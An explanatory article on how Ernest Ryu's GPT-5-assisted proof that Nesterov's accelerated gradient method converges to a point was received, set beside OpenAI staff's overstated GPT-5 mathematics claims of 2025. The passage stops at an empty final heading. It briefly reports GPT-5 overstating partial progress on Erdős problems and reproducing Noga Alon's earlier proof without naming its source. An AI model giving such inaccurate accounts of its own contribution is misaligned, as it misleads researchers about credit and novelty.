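# How Ernest Ryu's ChatGPT-assisted proof was received during the 2025 dispute over AI mathematics claims

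## The OpenAI mathematics claims of August and October 2025

Ernest Ryu is a mathematician who works on optimisation, the study of finding the lowest value of a function. On 21 October 2025, while at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he announced that he had used GPT-5 Pro in OpenAI's ChatGPT to settle an open question about Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a well-known optimisation algorithm from 1983. Ryu later joined OpenAI and appears as one of its researchers in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*.

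People had reason to be wary of Ryu's announcement. Twice in the previous nine weeks, OpenAI staff had said or implied that GPT-5 had produced new mathematics, but both times mathematicians had found equal or stronger results first. In August, the model wrote its own correct proof, but of a weaker theorem than the one people already had. The October claim was about published solutions, some of them decades old, that the model had found by searching.

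### August: a step size for gradient descent

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said in August 2025 that GPT-5 Pro had proved new mathematics. The result concerned convex functions. A convex function is bowl-shaped: every local minimum is a global one, although the bottom of the bowl may be a flat region instead of a single point. The basic way to find the bottom is gradient descent, which takes repeated steps downhill, each proportional to the slope. From a position xₖ it moves to

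xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ),

where ∇f is the slope and η (eta) is the step size, which stays fixed throughout.

If the step size η is too large, gradient descent overshoots. The limit on η depends on how quickly the function's slope can change. A function is L-smooth if its slope changes at a rate of at most L, so a larger L means a smaller safe step. The textbook result is that gradient descent converges on smooth convex functions if and only if η is below 2/L.

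The question in August was a newer one. It was whether the descending curve made by plotting the function's value after each step and joining the points is convex, meaning that each step lowers the value by no more than the step before it. With long steps, the curve can fail to be convex even though the function's slope flattens out towards the bottom. The method still converges, but a later step lowers the value by more than an earlier one did.

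Human mathematicians had raised this question in a paper. In its first version, they proved that the curve is always convex for step sizes up to 1/L and can fail to be convex above 1.75/L, but they could not determine what happens in between. GPT-5 Pro, working from that version, proved that the curve is always convex up to 1.5/L. By then, the mathematicians had already posted a second version proving that it is always convex up to 1.75/L.

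Bubeck's own account of the test is the opening case study in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), which came out that November. He uploaded the first version as a PDF and asked the model to improve the step-size condition without adding any assumptions. It answered after 17 and a half minutes. The proof is short. Write Dₖ for the drop in value at step k, so that the claim becomes "Dₖ₊₁ is never larger than Dₖ". Smoothness gives a lower bound on Dₖ, and convexity gives an upper bound on Dₖ₊₁. Subtract the second bound from the first, apply one more standard inequality for smooth convex functions, and what remains is

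Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) ‖Δₖ‖²,

where Δₖ is the change in slope between the two positions. The right-hand side cannot be negative as long as η is at most 1.5/L, and that is the theorem.

The model's proof uses only standard inequalities, and Bubeck described it as a more canonical variant of the proof in the paper's first version. The model did not reach the 1.75/L result, whose human proof needed a further idea, a clever weighting of several inequalities so that certain terms cancel.

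Ryu, who knew this area well, judged at the time that an experienced PhD student could do the work in a few hours and that the model had done no better than human experts. In November, Bubeck similarly estimated that some experts would have needed hours and most a few days. But he had changed how he described the result since August. He now placed it in a chapter on the independent rediscovery of known results, called it a warm-up for the rest of the collection, and said the aim was to see whether GPT-5 could reproduce a recent theorem.

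That label fits better than the August one. The proof was new in that it differed from the published one, but anyone could already look up the best step size. Two details count in the model's favour, though both rest on Bubeck's word. He checked its reasoning for web searches, which could have led it to the second version, and found none. This was also the only paper he tried, so the result was not the best of many attempts. He added in a single sentence that OpenAI's internal models, given a few hours, had derived the full 1.75/L without seeing the paper.

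### October: the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started collecting them for his own use and put the list online at erdosproblems.com. By the end of October 2025 it held 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open".

The October dispute was about what a problem's listed status meant. Erdős's questions and their answers are scattered, and Bloom could mark a problem "solved" only once he knew of a solution. Some problems therefore changed status without anyone proving anything new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems changed status between January 2024 and August 2025, and that in some cases the solution was already years old.

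The episode began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, gave ChatGPT problem 339. He told Scientific American that he had been trying it as a way to look for references. The problem starts from a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of the set. Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked whether the sums of exactly r different members must then make up at least some fixed share of all whole numbers. They posed this in a 100-page paper full of other problems, which some 700 later works cite, so checking the citations by hand would have taken a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution in the literature on the first query, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they ran the same kind of search on the rest of the open list.

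The public part of the dispute lasted about a week. On 12 October, Bubeck posted on X that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had just "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His wording made clear that he was not claiming a new proof.

On 17 October Sellke posted the results of the wider search. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports that he said GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. This was accurate, provided the reader knew what a listing on Bloom's site meant. Bubeck shared the news the same day in looser terms with an audience of about 100,000. The Decoder faults him in particular for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what the model had contributed.

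Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. This was false. Sellke's ambiguous wording had referred to the problems' status in a web catalogue, not to whether mathematicians had already solved them.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references he personally had not known about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he was unaware of a paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, wrote "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards." Yuchen Jin, co-founder of Hyperbolic Labs, called for better peer review of claims that AI had discovered something, in a reply that Landymore highlighted in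 *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*.

*Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Weil deleted his post and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Bubeck also deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood him. The AI critic Gary Marcus did not believe him and wrote in *Erdosgate* that he knew of nobody who did, but he also reproduced parts of Bubeck's later, longer explanation. In it, Bubeck said that his excitement had never been about AI discovering results on its own, that his first post was tongue-in-cheek, and that the moment called for "a more serious tone". The post of 12 October supports Bubeck's account of what he had meant, since it explicitly described the solution as old, but it does not help Weil's case, because his sentence had only one natural reading.

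### What the search had found

Sawhney and Sellke give the details in a chapter of the November collection. For every problem marked "open", they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to look for a solution despite the label, or for partial progress if it found none. They used both the ordinary ChatGPT interface and automated queries. They count ten problems with previously published solutions, ten more (not eleven) with noteworthy partial results, and one misprint in a problem's statement. The references were mostly accurate and easy to check, and they saw no invented ones, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

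An ordinary search engine could not have found some of these solutions. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor his question. It proves a more general theorem in different terms, so a reader has to notice that the problem is a special case. The solution to problem 1043 is in a passing comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier article in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For problem 750, the published result addressed a slightly different question, and the model supplied the easy step from that result to the partial answer.

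Some press accounts were also wrong, but in the opposite direction. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. According to Sawhney and Sellke, they had asked the model for references to other people's papers, and it returned them. The false claim of originality came from a vice president. Even while correcting Weil, Bloom called the model's literature search "already useful and impressive enough".

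Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, similarly saw the most immediate use of AI in mathematics as speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, The Decoder reported. He saw only "isolated examples of progress" on hard open questions and wanted human experts to review the output. He and Bloom began noting on the Erdős site when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution to a problem and found nothing. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. It is weak evidence, but more than the label "open" had offered before.

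A certificate of that kind matters because a proof that seems new may already exist in the literature. In one case from the November collection, two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a coding theory problem that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it produced an elegant, correct proof of one half of the answer. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without giving the source, although a new query, made after they knew of Alon's paper, did find it. Unlike Weil, who had presented retrieved papers as discoveries, Guruswami and Gopalan did not at first realize that their proof had probably been retrieved. Anyone who announced an AI-assisted proof that autumn had to expect to be asked whether it had already been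 published.

### How OpenAI announced later results

OpenAI's next big Erdős claim came on 20 May 2026, when the company announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time, outside mathematicians had checked the proof before the announcement, and nine of them, including Bloom, had written a companion paper. OpenAI (2026) released that paper with the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning.

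The people who had run the October search were now checking the argument. In the companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, Daniel Litt, another of the nine, recalls that Sellke and Sawhney, both at OpenAI by then, asked him to verify the argument because he knew the number theory it used. Bloom calls the result "surprising and impressive", but says that his surprise faded somewhat when he learned that it was a counterexample, and further when he saw that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it has taught us something new about the problem, an answer OpenAI printed in its announcement. He also insists that the human mathematicians had improved the proof significantly.

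OpenAI solicited the companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, so the company chose its own commentators, unlike in usual peer review. The original proof also listed "OpenAI" as its only author. Still, Bloom had read the proof and written his assessment before the public heard of it in May, whereas in October he had learned of a claim about his own website from a post on X.

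By September 2026 OpenAI faced the same kind of difficulty on a larger scale, since it now reported solving more than a hundred problems and had to decide how to release the solutions. It approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They preferred to form an independent group, and OpenAI agreed. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine members, who are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group, which promises to publish its recommendations. Two of the members, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, had also worked on the companion paper in May.

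Martin Hairer, a member of AGMAI, traces the group to OpenAI's response to a critical public statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) calls OpenAI's effort to engage with mathematicians belated and minimal, and expects AI companies to spin whatever the group says. He complains of high-profile results that appear on privately controlled websites with "abject levels of scholarship" and little effort at presentation. Unlike Bloom in October 2025, Hairer does not say the results were old. He worries about who gets credit for the ideas and whether people will understand them.

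## The problem Ryu chose and how the proof was found

Ryu asked whether the positions an algorithm passes through always settle at one point. Yurii Nesterov published the algorithm in 1983 as a faster version of gradient descent and proved that it brings a function's value down to the minimum, but in the next four decades nobody could prove that the positions always settle.

### The algorithm and the open question

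Gradient descent looks only at the slope where it stands. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method (NAG) adds momentum: before each step downhill, it first carries on some way in the direction of its last move. Each round has two parts,

xₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/L)∇f(yₖ),

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ).

The x's are the positions, and the y's are the look-ahead points where the method measures the slope. L is the same smoothness constant that set the safe step size in the August dispute. The numbers tₖ control the momentum. One standard choice is tₖ = (k + 2)/2, which makes the momentum factor k/(k + 3). This factor rises from 0 towards 1, so late in a run the method keeps almost all of its momentum.

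After k steps, the gap between the current value and the minimum shrinks at the rate 1/k for gradient descent and at the faster rate 1/k² for NAG. No method that relies on slopes alone can guarantee a better rate than 1/k².

A shrinking gap means the method is approaching the bottom of the bowl. If the bottom is a single point, the positions have to approach that point. But if the bottom is a flat region, every position in it is a minimiser, a point where the function takes its lowest value. The method could then drift around the region forever, or swing from one side to the other, while the gap still went to zero. Point convergence means that the positions settle at one minimiser.

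Gradient descent has point convergence because, with a step size of 1/L, no step takes it further from any minimiser. A step of NAG can increase that distance, because its momentum can carry it past a minimiser and away on the other side.

Bauschke and Moursi (2026), in *Understanding FISTA's weak convergence*, give an example in which methods with and without momentum converge to different points. The method with momentum is FISTA, an extension of NAG that can also handle constraints. The minimisers form a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and both methods start at (5, 0). The version without momentum converges to the endpoint (1, 0). FISTA converges to a point near the middle of the segment, at about (0.483, 0.517), which Bauschke and Moursi found numerically but could not derive a formula for. Before October 2025, no general theorem guaranteed that FISTA with its original settings would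 converge to a point.

### A ball with fading friction

Ryu did not start with NAG itself. In 2014 Su, Boyd and Candès had shown that if the steps become very small, NAG's positions trace out a smooth path X(t) that obeys a differential equation, the Nesterov ODE:

X″ + (r/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

Here X′ is velocity and X″ is acceleration. The equation describes something like a ball rolling in a bowl, with friction r/t that fades over time. The case r = 3 matches NAG. The momentum factor k/(k + 3) equals 1 − 3/(k + 3), so the method loses a fraction 3/(k + 3) of its momentum at each step. In continuous time, this loss becomes friction of 3/t.

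Suppose the ball rolls onto a flat valley floor at time t with speed v. The slope there is zero, so only friction acts on the ball, and at a later time s its speed is v(t/s)ʳ. Adding up the distance over all later times gives at most

v·t/(r − 1),

provided r is greater than 1. With r = 3, t = 4 and v = 0.5, the ball slides 0.5 × 4/2 = 1 unit and stops there. With r = 1, the distance grows like a logarithm and has no finite bound, so the ball will cross a floor of any width. Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, turn this into a counterexample for every r up to 1. Their valley has a floor from −1 to 1 and a curved wall on each side. A ball released at 2 rolls back and forth across the floor forever.

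So with r = 3, a ball that stays on the floor comes to rest. The general case is harder because the ball may repeatedly reach the edge of the floor before friction stops it, climb the slope and come back. Its later crossings need not be shorter, since the bound depends on v times t. A ball that enters at time 400 with a speed of 0.005 can also slide 1 unit. In two or more dimensions, the ball can also come back at a different place and in a different direction each time.

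Mathematicians had proved that each trajectory converges to a single minimiser when r is above 3. Attouch, Chbani and Riahi (2017), in *Rate of convergence of the Nesterov accelerated gradient method*, proved the same for r = 3 when the ball moves along a line. In higher dimensions, the known results for r = 3 needed extra assumptions about the function.

The method that works above 3 depends on an integral. Write f* for the minimum value. Attouch and colleagues show that

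∫ t·(f(X(t)) − f*) dt ≤ C/(r − 3),

where C depends on how the ball starts. Above 3 the right-hand side is finite, which helps to prove that the trajectory settles. As r comes down to 3 the bound grows without limit, and at r = 3 it gives no information. The known rate does not help, because if the gap f(X) − f* shrinks only like 1/t², then t times the gap shrinks like 1/t, and the integral of 1/t is infinite. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen (2025), in *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*, call it unclear whether any estimate of this kind holds at r = 3. A proof for r = 3 therefore had to manage without one.

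### The proof for r = 3

The proof starts from an energy function, a quantity that never increases along the trajectory. Choose any minimiser z and define

E_z(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½‖tX′ + 2(X − z)‖².

The first term measures how high the ball is above the valley floor. The second combines its velocity with its position relative to z. Differentiate E_z, use the Nesterov ODE with r = 3 to replace the acceleration, and most terms cancel. What remains is

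dE_z/dt = 2t·(f(X) − f* − ⟨∇f(X), X − z⟩),

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. For a convex function the expression in parentheses is never positive, so E_z never increases. It cannot fall below zero either, so it settles at some limit.

It follows that the gap f(X) − f* is at most E_z(0)/t², so it goes to zero. It also follows, by a short calculation, that a ball starting from rest at time 0 never gets further from z than it was at the start, so the trajectory is bounded. Neither fact was new. Su, Boyd and Candès had already used this energy function, and Attouch and colleagues had proved that the trajectory is bounded.

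A bounded trajectory has at least one cluster point, a point it keeps coming arbitrarily close to. Because the gap goes to zero, every cluster point is a minimiser. If there is only one, the trajectory converges to it and the proof is finished. So suppose there are two, z₁ and z₂, and the ball keeps travelling between them.

The next step is to compare the energy measured from z₁ with the energy measured from z₂. Let h₁ and h₂ be the squared distances from the ball to the two points. Multiplying out the square in the energy function gives

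E_z = t²(f(X) − f*) + ½t²‖X′‖² + 2h + t·h′,

where h is the squared distance to z and h′ is its rate of change. The first two terms are the hard ones. They depend on the ball's height and speed, which can trade off against each other each time the ball climbs a slope and rolls back down. But neither term contains z. They are the same in both energies, so they vanish when one energy is subtracted from the other. With D = h₁ − h₂ and H = E_z₁ − E_z₂, what remains is the linear equation

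t·D′ + 2D = H.

The function f no longer appears in it. Both energies settle at limits, so H does too; call its limit H∞. Multiplying the equation by t turns the left-hand side into the derivative of t²D, and integrating from a starting time t₀ gives

D(t) = (t₀²/t²)·D(t₀) + (1/t²)∫ s·H(s) ds,

with the integral running from t₀ to t. The first term fades away. The second is, in the long run, half of a weighted average of H over the past, with later times counting for more. Since H settles at H∞, its average does too, and D tends to H∞/2.

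That rules out two different cluster points. Whenever the ball comes close to z₁, h₁ is close to zero and D is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖². Whenever it comes close to z₂, D is close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖². If z₁ and z₂ were the points 0 and 2 on a line, for example, D would have to keep returning close to −4 and +4, which is impossible for a quantity with a single limit. The two values must therefore be equal, so the distance between z₁ and z₂ is zero. They are the same point, and the trajectory converges.

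The old method was to control the ball's height and speed well enough to show that it settles. In this proof, height and speed drop out of the calculation, and only D is needed, which measures how far along the line from z₁ to z₂ the ball is. Boţ and colleagues call the proof "surprisingly simple", and Bauschke and Moursi think undergraduates who have taken introductory courses in the subject could follow their exposition of the NAG version.

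### From the equation back to NAG

A theorem about a differential equation does not automatically hold for the algorithm it models, so NAG needed its own proof. It follows the same plan. Nesterov's analysis provides an energy function for the algorithm, built around an auxiliary sequence zₖ that satisfies

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/tₖ)xₖ + (1/tₖ)zₖ₊₁.

Each new position is therefore a weighted average of the old position and a point zₖ₊₁. The energy function keeps the z's bounded, so the x's are bounded as well. Now take two supposed cluster points and subtract their energies. The function values cancel again, leaving

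hₖ₊₁ + (tₖ − 1)(hₖ₊₁ − hₖ) = (2/L)Hₖ₊₁,

where hₖ is now the difference between the squared distances from xₖ to the two points, and Hₖ is the difference between the energies. This is the step-by-step counterpart of t·D′ + 2D = H.

The right-hand side converges, so Jang and Ryu need only show that hₖ does too. They use a lemma that Boţ and three colleagues had published earlier in 2025, which applies as long as the sum of the terms 1/(tₖ − 1) is infinite. For NAG, tₖ is at most k + 1, so the sum is at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. Bauschke and Moursi show why this condition matters with a sequence for which the sum is finite. The combination on the left is always zero, but hₖ tends to about 0.272. Since the lemma shows that hₖ converges for NAG, the two cluster points coincide as before.

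### Twelve hours over three evenings

Ryu said in the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* that he had already spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and failed to solve it. He tried again after an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and people began to argue online about whether ChatGPT could do research. He decided to test ChatGPT on the problem himself rather than follow the argument.

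According to OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT as research partner in mathematical optimization* (2026), Ryu wanted a problem that had been open long enough for other people to have tried it, but was simple enough that a short proof might exist. This gave the model a better chance than a typical open problem would have.

Ryu worked on three consecutive evenings, from eight, when his son went to bed, until midnight. The model's first proof contained a calculation mistake, which he corrected. He added the correct steps to a growing prompt, and when an approach failed, he pushed the model towards a different one. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025) reports that he tried nearly a dozen approaches. Ryu also found that the model checked an argument better in a new chat than in the one where it had produced it.

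Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong, but some of the ideas in them seemed new and worth pursuing. When they saw such an idea, even if it was partly wrong, they picked out the useful part and asked ChatGPT to develop it. They describe their work as filtering out errors, keeping a consistent list of established facts, spotting promising directions and deciding when an approach was exhausted. They do not say which of them did what. In OpenAI's accounts, only Ryu works with ChatGPT.

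Ryu told OpenAI Academy that ChatGPT had let him explore possible routes three to ten times faster, and said on the podcast that the problem might have taken him a month without it. These are guesses, and he gave OpenAI a different one, saying that he would have given up after three days without the model. If so, ChatGPT helped partly by keeping him going, because its steady supply of new ideas made the problem seem within reach.

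Ryu checked the finished argument several times and had a student verify it. He then announced it on X because he thought that would be more fun than just writing a paper. His 21 October post covered the Nesterov ODE with r = 3. More posts followed daily, and on 24 October he announced the proof for NAG itself. Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, who had built on his first post, sent him their own proof for NAG that same day.

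ChatGPT needed much less help with the NAG proof. Jang and Ryu gave it the finished argument for the ODE, stated the theorem they wanted and told it to prove the theorem using the same ideas. According to OpenAI Academy, a single prompt was enough.

### Who supplied the final argument

The published accounts disagree about the most important step. Jang and Ryu write that ChatGPT generated candidate arguments, helped rule out unproductive directions and did "ultimately produce the final proof argument". On the podcast, Ryu called his part "the role of the verifier". He had corrected the model's mistakes and steered it towards approaches that seemed new to him, and after a while, he said, "there was a proof and I checked it".

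OpenAI's feature of November 2025 gives Ryu more of the credit. In that version, the turning point came when the model proposed a way of restructuring the equations behind NAG. The proposal was "not correct as written", but Ryu saw something useful in its structure, developed it rigorously on his own and then tested it by asking the model targeted questions. OpenAI adds that the model suggested several of the key steps but could not assemble them into a complete proof. The company does not identify the restructuring. Its description would fit the subtraction that leaves the linear equation for D, but that is a guess.

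By February 2026, the emphasis had moved back towards ChatGPT's role. OpenAI Academy wrote that on the third night ChatGPT had made a small leap that "looked different" enough to unlock the proof, and that Ryu had guided it to the point where it "cracked the problem".

Some of the disagreement may be a matter of wording. By the third evening, the prompt contained steps that Ryu had already checked and corrected. If the model then added the missing idea with an error in it, and Ryu repaired the error, he could reasonably say that ChatGPT had produced the argument, and OpenAI could reasonably say that the model had not produced a complete proof. But the accounts still conflict on whether Ryu checked a finished proof or worked out a faulty suggestion alone.

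The paper deserves more weight on this point because it is Jang and Ryu's own account, written within days of the discovery, whereas the feature is OpenAI's retelling a month later. Oddly, OpenAI gave the model it sells less credit than the mathematicians did, possibly because it had been publicly embarrassed over the Erdős problems only five weeks earlier. OpenAI also reports that Ryu did not list the model as an author because he decided he had used it as a tool.

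## How supporters and sceptics read the case

Ryu called ChatGPT a tool when he explained why it was not an author. He has also called it a collaborator, and by April 2026 he was describing his result as an open problem solved by AI. Other commentators also disagreed, less about whether the theorem was true than about how much of it to credit to the model.

### Why ChatGPT is not an author

Jang and Ryu state in their abstract that ChatGPT "heavily assisted" the discovery, and their title also mentions the AI's help. But they list only themselves as authors.

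Ryu kept to the style of an ordinary journal article partly because, as he told OpenAI, he wanted the paper to show "classical mathematicians" what GPT-5 could do for them. He tidied the argument, wrote the text himself and submitted it for peer review, which OpenAI expected to take 12 to 18 months.

The word "tool" does not quite fit his other remarks in that interview. He called GPT-5 "a very unusual collaborator" and compared working with it to working with a competent student. A student who suggested several key steps of a proof would normally be a co-author.

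A better argument for leaving the model off the author list came up on the OpenAI Podcast, where Ryu and Bubeck were guests. Mathematicians risk their reputations when they sign a paper, and whoever controls an AI agent should likewise take responsibility for its work. ChatGPT cannot answer for a mistake as Jang and Ryu can. On this view, the author list records who vouches for the proof, and the abstract should explain where the ideas came from. OpenAI took a different approach in May 2026, when its proof about unit distances named the company as the only author.

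### The case for a real contribution

Ryu made his strongest claim for the model on the OpenAI Podcast of 28 April 2026, where he called his result one of the earliest cases of a "genuinely open" mathematical problem "being solved by AI".

"Genuinely open" matters here because the models had earlier succeeded on Olympiad problems, whose answers were already known. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began to experiment with them. Nobody knew whether NAG's positions always settle, and Ryu and others had tried and failed to prove it.

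Ryu's enthusiasm in October doesn't contradict his cool verdict in August. Much of the difference arises because the August proof was weaker than a theorem people had already proved, whereas there was no human theorem to compare with the October proof.

In its November 2025 feature, OpenAI claimed less for GPT-5 than Ryu later did. It wrote that the model "was not inventing new mathematical tools and principles", but was good at using existing ones and at finding ideas in papers slightly outside Ryu's field. It added that his success depended heavily on his expertise. Ryu said users must know their subject well enough to tell a good idea from a mistake.

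Even so, a theorem can be new when its proof uses only old tools, and mathematicians often publish such theorems. OpenAI Academy describes the new core of Ryu's proof as about a page long and says it met the standard for a publishable advance. Bubeck said on the podcast that it was still unclear how far AI could get by recombining known ideas with a little reasoning, or whether some discoveries need a spark of genius that only humans have. He was not sure that even Einstein's relativity needed such a spark.

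Ryu's estimate that ChatGPT made him three to ten times faster is harder to use as evidence. He spent twelve hours with the model, so the estimate implies 36 to 120 hours without it. At four hours an evening, that is 9 to 30 evenings, which fits his other guesses of several weeks or a month. But he had already spent more than 40 hours without AI and failed, so 36 hours looks too low. The estimate is also about how fast he could explore possible routes, which helps only if one of them leads to a proof.

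Ryu told OpenAI, "If you want the model to fail, it will fail." He meant this as advice to be patient, and it is a fair warning about tests run by people who expect nothing from AI. But a patient expert who keeps correcting the model may supply much of the work it later gets credit for.

He said in the same interview that he planned to use AI in his research "all the time" from then on. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, 2026) presents AutoOPT, a system for discovering the best possible algorithms among those that rely on slopes, as gradient descent and NAG do. A numerical search first designs the algorithm, then language models work out an exact description of it and a proof that it converges. A computer checks every step of the proof in a language called Lean, and people interpret the result and write it up. On the podcast,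 Ryu described his own part in the NAG proof as that of the verifier, a job that Lean mostly does in AutoOPT.

### Crediting the expert and the model together

Jacob Pfau was more interested in what Ryu and ChatGPT had done together. That October, he recommended Ryu's posts in a series of short posts on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI.

Pfau described the collaboration in terms of time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can handle, measured by how long the task would take a person. Pfau argued that Ryu had a long-horizon view of the problem, which helped him notice when an approach was probably a dead end, find the useful ideas in answers that were usually flawed, and pick the most tractable nearby problem to start on. That choice helped because the proof for the differential equation carried over easily to NAG itself.

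Pfau called this a "centaur regime", after the chess term for a human and a computer playing as a team. He concluded that researchers should measure what people and AI can do together instead of what AI can do alone, and think about which safety concerns arise from such collaboration.

A benchmark from that December shows how misleading a test of the AI alone could be. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5-Thinking and three rival models 253 exercises from a graduate textbook on randomised algorithms. GPT-5-Thinking got 47.4% of them right, solving 14 of the 15 exercises in one chapter and 2 of the 28 in another. It would have been hard to guess from those scores that a related model had helped to settle a decades-old question two months earlier. The comparison is loose, since Ryu used GPT-5 Pro in a different field,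 but most of the arguments it gave him were also wrong. In the benchmark, people checked the answers, but no expert worked with the model to correct the promising wrong ones.

Cao and colleagues also discuss several recent papers in which mathematicians used language models, including Jang and Ryu's. They find that the models mostly supply ideas and people make the proofs rigorous. In one of the other papers, GPT-5 Pro suggested a function as a counterexample to a conjecture, and its authors verified it by hand. But Cao and colleagues understate the model's part in Ryu's case. They write that Jang and Ryu gave ChatGPT the "known proof" for continuous time and asked it to extend the result. That proof was only days old, and ChatGPT had helped find it.

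Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had described a similar experience in September 2025. He wrote that AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good, but "can help you get unstuck if you otherwise know what you're doing" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some mathematicians were more sceptical. Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan wrote in 2025 that language models were no use for finding mathematical errors in papers, which did not surprise him given how many errors they made themselves. Ryu, however, did not rely on ChatGPT's checking alone.

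On the OpenAI Podcast, Bubeck gave another reason to credit the expert, saying that non-mathematicians had the same models but were not suddenly proving new theorems. Some had posted proofs tens of pages long that turned out to be wrong. He too compared the work to a professor talking with a student, but unlike Pfau, he saw this as a stage to get past. He thought real breakthroughs would need models that could work on their own for weeks or months.

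### The sceptical reply

Another LessWrong user replied to Pfau that stories about a language model proving an important open conjecture always turned out to be less than they seemed. The commenter gave four usual reasons:

- The model only wrote code to go through some cases or improve a bound.
- An expert spent so long working with the model that it is unclear which of them was driving the proof.
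- The result was not really new. Either the expert already knew how to prove it, or other people improved or independently proved it straight away, which the commenter found suspicious.
- Nobody seems to care about the result.

The commenter thought that the expert's involvement and the lack of novelty were the problems in Ryu's case.

The August and Erdős claims gave good grounds for suspicion, since in both cases human mathematicians had got there first.

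Ryu's account of how he steered and corrected the model supports the point about the expert. That point is a strong objection to saying that AI solved the problem, but it only slightly weakens Pfau's view, because Pfau credited Ryu and the model together.

The objection about novelty is weaker. A result is not new if somebody has already published it or if the expert already knew the proof, but Ryu had tried and failed to find a proof. The commenter's evidence was that a group of specialists reached a similar result that same month. Pfau had also mentioned the group, but as a useful human baseline for judging the collaboration. The group's work suggests that experts had become able to solve the problem, not that the answer was already known when Ryu started. ChatGPT may therefore have brought the answer forward by less than he believed.

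The commenter was right not to apply the other two reasons. Jang and Ryu proved a general theorem without enumerating cases by computer, and the specialists' interest shows that people cared about it.

The commenter's expectation soon stopped holding in general. By April 2026, Bubeck said, ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal models had produced more than ten completely new solutions to Erdős problems that were good enough for top combinatorics journals. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture followed in May. These results show that models became able to prove new theorems, but not whether Ryu or ChatGPT led their work together in October 2025.

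### Specialists and the press

OpenAI Academy reports that the optimisation community reacted to Ryu's announcement with "surprise and excitement", but names nobody. Specialists who wrote papers about the result, including Boţ and colleagues, and Bauschke and Moursi, remarked on how simple the argument was.

Supporters can say that ChatGPT helped Ryu find a short proof that experts had missed for decades. Sceptics can answer that he had deliberately looked for a problem that might have a short proof, so his success is little evidence of how the model would do on harder ones.

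The Decoder covered Ryu's result and the Erdős dispute in the same article. It called Bubeck's Erdős post misleading but made no such complaint about Ryu, reporting that he "says he solved" the problem using ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its headline that GPT-5 helped Ryu solve it. Both gave the main credit to the mathematician, while Ryu himself described the problem as solved by AI.

### Ryu's ties to OpenAI

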